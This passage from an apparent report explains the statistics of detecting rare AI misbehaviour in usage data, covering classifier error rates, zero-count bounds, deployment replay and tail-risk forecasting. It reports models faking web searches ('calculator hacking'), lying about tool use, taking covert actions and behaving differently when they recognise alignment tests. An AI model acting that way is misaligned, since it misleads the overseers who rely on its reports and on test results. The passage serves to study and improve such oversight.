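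METR wants companies to keep systematic records of these incidents and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of further cases across the major AI companies. Company records would cover the training runs and evaluations that usage reports omit, but they would include only incidents that somebody noticed.

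## What aggregate counts can establish about rare situations

A usage report can contain no cases of a serious situation even though thousands have occurred. The sample size, the rules for publishing small groups and the classifier's accuracy determine how many cases the report rules out. Only conversations involving that situation show how a model behaves in it, and a sample of a million conversations may contain just ten of them.

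### Small groups disappear

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent doing companies' paperwork comes across falsified safety records in 1 conversation in 100,000. A sample of a million conversations would then contain 10 such cases on average.

Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size for Clio, and Google used the same minimum in its image study. A group of ten would be well below that minimum, and the ten conversations might never form their own group. They would probably be grouped with thousands of others about compliance paperwork, and the model that describes that larger group might not read any of the ten.

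With five million conversations, the expected number of cases is 50, but the actual number would fall below 50 nearly half the time by chance. An analyst would need about 6.2 million conversations for a 95% chance of reaching 50, and all the cases would have to be placed in the same group. They would also have to come from enough accounts or, in Anthropic's study of agent actions, enough customers. If one shipping company's agent found falsified records 60 times, the group would be large enough but would still be left out because every case came from one customer.

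In Urania, Liu and colleagues add noise to group sizes, which has a similar effect. If ε were 0.1 for the group sizes and the threshold were 50, for example, a group of 10 real cases would pass only if the noise added at least 40, which happens about 1% of the time. An empty group would pass about 0.35% of the time. So the situation would nearly always stay hidden, and the few small groups that did appear would be mixed with empty ones.

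A targeted classifier is not subject to the minimum group size. The analyst asks the same yes-or-no question about every conversation, such as whether the assistant came across records that seemed falsified, and counts the yes answers. The total then includes all ten cases, whichever groups they would have been sorted into. OpenAI estimated rates of acute crisis in roughly this way, down to 0.01% of messages.

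A targeted classifier can't find situations that nobody thought to look for, though, and its counts still include the noise. With an ε of 0.1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14, which is too large to detect the ten cases reliably. With an ε of 2, the value in OpenAI's first Signals release, the standard deviation would be less than 1, so the count would be readable, but the privacy guarantee would be much weaker.

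### Most flags can be false

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. Together with the prevalence, they determine what an analyst will measure:

measured share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Take an illustrative prevalence of 0.01%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The measured share is

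0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.00109

or 0.109%, about 11 times the true prevalence. A million conversations would divide up like this:

| | Situation present | Situation absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 |

About 92% of the 1,090 flags are false, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. Harmless conversations are so common that these rare errors outnumber the real cases.

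An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can work backwards:

prevalence = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives the correct 0.01%. But the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. Using 99.95% instead of 99.9% would give 0.066%, more than six times too high, and using 99.89% would give a value slightly below zero, which is impossible.

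Comparing two periods helps if the classifier's error rates stay the same, because the false flags then cancel out. But if the prevalence in this example doubled to 0.02%, the measured share would rise only from 0.109% to 0.118%, and a slight change in how people write about safety records could cause the same rise.

A better remedy is to have a more accurate model reread the flagged conversations. If it kept the 90 real cases and wrongly accepted only 1% of the false ones, 90 of the remaining 100 flags would be correct. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes, but both might mistake a training exercise about falsified records for a real case.

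### What a count of zero rules out

If a situation has prevalence *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that a situation with a rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. Any higher rate would make that chance greater, so finding no cases in a sample of that size suggests that the rate is no higher than that.

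If the classifier misses some cases, the bound becomes

3 / (n × sensitivity)

Suppose a company examines a million conversations with a classifier that recognises half of the real cases, and it finds none. The bound is 3 / (1,000,000 × 0.5), or 6 per million, so the company can't rule out 6,000 cases in a billion conversations. A billion conversations is a realistic total for a service as large as ChatGPT, which handles billions of messages a day.

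The sensitivity is usually the least reliable number in this calculation. If nobody has ever found a real case, researchers can test the classifier only on invented ones, which are probably easier to recognise. If the true sensitivity were 5% rather than 50%, the bound would be 60 per million. The calculation also assumes that no false flags remain, which usually requires someone to have reviewed every flag.

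The same formula limits how well researchers can check specificity. If they test a classifier on 1,000 harmless conversations and it flags none, they can conclude only that its specificity is probably at least 99.7%. At 99.7%, it would still produce 3,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations.

The bound depends on three further assumptions:

- **Independent cases.** Conversations from one person tend to be alike. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. If a situation appeared in none of them (a hypothetical result), the bound would be 7.5 per million counting every session as independent. If each person's sessions either all contained the situation or all lacked it, the study would have only 235,000 independent cases, and the bound would be about 13 per million.
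- **Random sampling.** A zero in consumer chat gives no bound for the API, and a zero in a sample without banned accounts gives none for the people behind those accounts.
- **Stable traffic.** A bound from March may be wrong by June if the company has released an agent that can make payments in the meantime.

An OpenAI team has published the numbers needed for a bound of this kind. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for types of misaligned behaviour that the company wasn't already tracking. They assumed that their audit would find any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample but might miss rarer ones. They also allowed for up to ten unknown types and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. So they looked for the smallest prevalence θ that satisfies

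Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10

The answer is about 0.00286%, or 1 response in 35,000, nearly seven times the simple 3/n bound. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average.

The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. If the assumptions hold, this rules out any new type more common than 1 in 35,000. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have caught "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. The audit might still miss a carefully hidden deception.

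### Ten relevant cases in a million conversations

To learn how a model behaves when it finds falsified records, researchers can count only the conversations in which it finds some. If *m* cases include no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

In the illustrative sample of a million conversations with ten relevant cases, a perfect record gives

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

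So the model could be failing in a quarter of these rare situations. The other 999,990 conversations don't rule this out, because a model that explains osmosis and fixes login pages well may still conceal a safety problem.

Researchers would need 299 relevant cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is relevant, they would have to examine about 30 million conversations with a classifier that recognises every case, or about 60 million with one that recognises half.

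Even these calculations are too generous, because a classifier will tend to recognise good behaviour more easily than bad. Suppose the model handles 10 of 20 cases well and mishandles the other 10, and the classifier recognises nine of the well-handled cases but only one of the mishandled ones. Researchers would then measure a failure rate of 10% when the true rate was 50%.

The million conversations do establish something about the total amount of harm:

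failures per conversation = prevalence × failure rate

If the classifier recognises every failure and finds none in a million conversations, there are probably no more than 3 failures per million under current conditions. That may be all a company needs to know about its existing chat product. But if conversations involving falsified records are rare enough in that product, the model could still fail in 26% of them. If the company then launched an agent for safety inspectors, and falsified records turned up in 1 in 1,000 of its conversations, the same model could fail 260 times per million conversations.

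### Sampling where the cases are

Researchers can find more relevant cases by searching the traffic most likely to contain them. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a future way to estimate rare risks, with a correction so that the extra cases don't inflate the estimate.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 1% of a company's traffic comes from agents with access to inspection records, and that this 1% contains 80% of the cases. The overall prevalence is still 1 in 100,000. A researcher examines 500,000 conversations from these agents and 500,000 from everywhere else. The expected number of cases is about 400 in the first half and 1 in the second, compared with 10 in a random sample of a million. Weighting each part by its true share of traffic recovers the overall prevalence:

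0.01 × 400/500,000 + 0.99 × 1/500,000 ≈ 1/100,000

With 400 cases, researchers could learn a lot about how the model behaves. The prevalence estimate is weaker because a fifth of it comes from the single case found in the rest of the traffic. Finding zero or two cases there by chance would change the estimate by about 20%. Researchers must also choose the right 1% beforehand, and the company needs about 50 million conversations in total for the agents to supply 500,000.

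### Linking requests into sessions

Some situations, such as a care home manager's thefts hidden among ordinary-looking payments, are visible only across several requests. Anthropic can't reliably link related requests from its API customers. Those customers could presumably send a job number with every request, but this would tell Anthropic more about how their businesses operate.

Linking requests should raise a classifier's sensitivity, but it also reduces the number of independent cases. Suppose a company examines a million tool calls from 20,000 jobs of 50 calls each and finds no theft. If it counts each call as a case, the upper bound on the theft rate is 3 per million calls. If it counts each job as a case, the bound is 3 per 20,000 jobs, or 150 per million. The second bound is higher but more useful, because an agent steals from residents over a whole job rather than in one call.

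### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can also test a new model on conversations that people had with an old one. OpenAI described an early version of this method, called production evaluations, in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues extended it in 2026. They remove identifying details from a real conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. Another model then grades the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. If OpenAI releases the new model, the researchers grade its real traffic the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

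OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of banned content changed by at least half after a release, replay correctly predicted the direction 12 times (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, was right 7 times (54%). This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

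A much simpler forecast is that the rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. That advantage is hard to use, because a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release.

The largest error was for calculator hacking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that perfect simulation would have left no error larger than a factor of about 2.5.

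OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts after the release, but before the team had looked at the results. The researchers later corrected two errors that had favoured their method. They sensibly say that the method's remaining statistical advantage over the usual test shouldn't count as confirmation.

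Replaying old conversations can reveal new behaviour, because the new model writes new responses, but it can't test situations that those conversations don't include. If no user gave the old model falsified records, the replay won't contain any. Williams and colleagues also left out API, Codex and enterprise traffic, as well as conversations with attached files, so their test would never have included an inspection report that a user uploaded.

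Running the ten relevant conversations 100 times each would produce 1,000 responses, which would help show how consistently the model behaves in those ten. The responses would still cover only ten situations, probably ones in which somebody had noticed the records.

Sample size also limits what replay can measure. OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

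Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A GPT-5.4-based judge was then shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

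This is a good result for ordinary sessions. But the original session helps the imitator less when the new model does something very different, such as breaking out of its test environment. A judge's difficulty with typical sessions is therefore weak evidence of how realistic the simulation would be in the most serious cases.

Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 from WildChat, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for the others. WildChat contains very little agent work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

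### Forecasting from a smaller sample

A behaviour that never appears in 1,000 tests may appear once millions of people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict this from the tests. A model can respond differently each time it gets the same request, so each request has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the first response is harmless. The researchers measured this "elicitation probability" for each test request and studied how the highest values grew as they added requests.

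Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that for large *n*,

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d × log n

where *c* and *d* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the line to a larger *n*.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests increases tenfold. If that pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000, which gives the worst of 100,000 requests a forecast probability of 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests might have considered the model safe.

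Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another model, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to tell a remote risk from a likely one, but not to decide between two similar models.

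The larger samples contained at most 1,000 times as many requests as the smaller ones, and both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users begin asking for different things. The method can predict that the worst of a million paperwork requests will be worse than the worst of a thousand, but it can't predict anything about falsified records if neither set contains them.

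Measuring elicitation probabilities is expensive because the harmful responses are rare. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which misses other ways of giving the same information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to estimate the probability of *any* harmful response. They alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change:

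estimated probability = (1/k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of sampled responses, *p* is the probability of a response under the original model, *q* is its probability under the altered model, and *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a harmful response makes up 10% of the altered model's output but only 0.01% of the original's (illustrative figures again). Each time it appears, it counts as 0.001, which is 0.01% divided by 10%. If it appears 50 times in 500 samples and no other response is harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is the correct 0.01%. In the researchers' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly.

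Angell and colleagues also showed that sampling a single response per request can miss harmful answers. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

The wording of a request also mattered a great deal. The model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a rewording with essentially the same meaning. So researchers who test a dangerous situation with only one wording could misjudge the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

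The method needs access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. They also chose questions likely to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often real users ask such questions.

### Constructed scenarios and models that recognise them

Test writers can create a rare situation as often as they like. If a model passes all of 300 varied scenarios with falsified records, it probably fails less than 1% of the time in scenarios of that kind.

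OpenAI used constructed scenarios to test whether training could reduce covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. It trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This drop would have been hard to measure from traffic. If the situation arose in 1 conversation in 100,000, the illustrative rate used earlier, a model that failed 0.4% of the time would fail once in 25 million conversations.

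OpenAI reported that some rare but serious failures remained. It also warned that the models might have behaved better because they had become better at recognising tests.

Models can recognise traditional tests very reliably. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, often relying on obvious features such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so replay largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests.

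A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it during the task, so the researchers also examined the models' written reasoning. In alignment tests, between 62% and 76% of transcripts contained reasoning about how the model was being overseen, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Between 1.2% and 26.8% of the test transcripts contained an explicit statement that the model was in an alignment test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

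Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced test results. OpenAI, which also published their work, gives Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3 as examples. Awareness can go with better or worse behaviour, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate.

More realistic scenarios should help. OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in internal use, and argues that tests should match the variety and length of real tasks. It says models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. A tester could also remove the identifying details from a real conversation and plant falsified records in it, though a model might notice that the records didn't fit.

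A model can also score well overall but poorly in the most serious scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll compared two rankings of 11 models, one from replayed WildChat conversations and the other from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating high-stakes scenarios. The rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something general about safety that also matters when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. If the scores mostly reflect common faults, developers should report results for each kind of serious scenario separately.

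Researchers can multiply a failure rate from constructed scenarios by a prevalence estimate from traffic. If the situation arises in at most 6 conversations per million and the model fails 0.4% of the time, there would be at most 24 failures per billion conversations. But if the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, and its real failure rate is 13%, there could be as many as 780.
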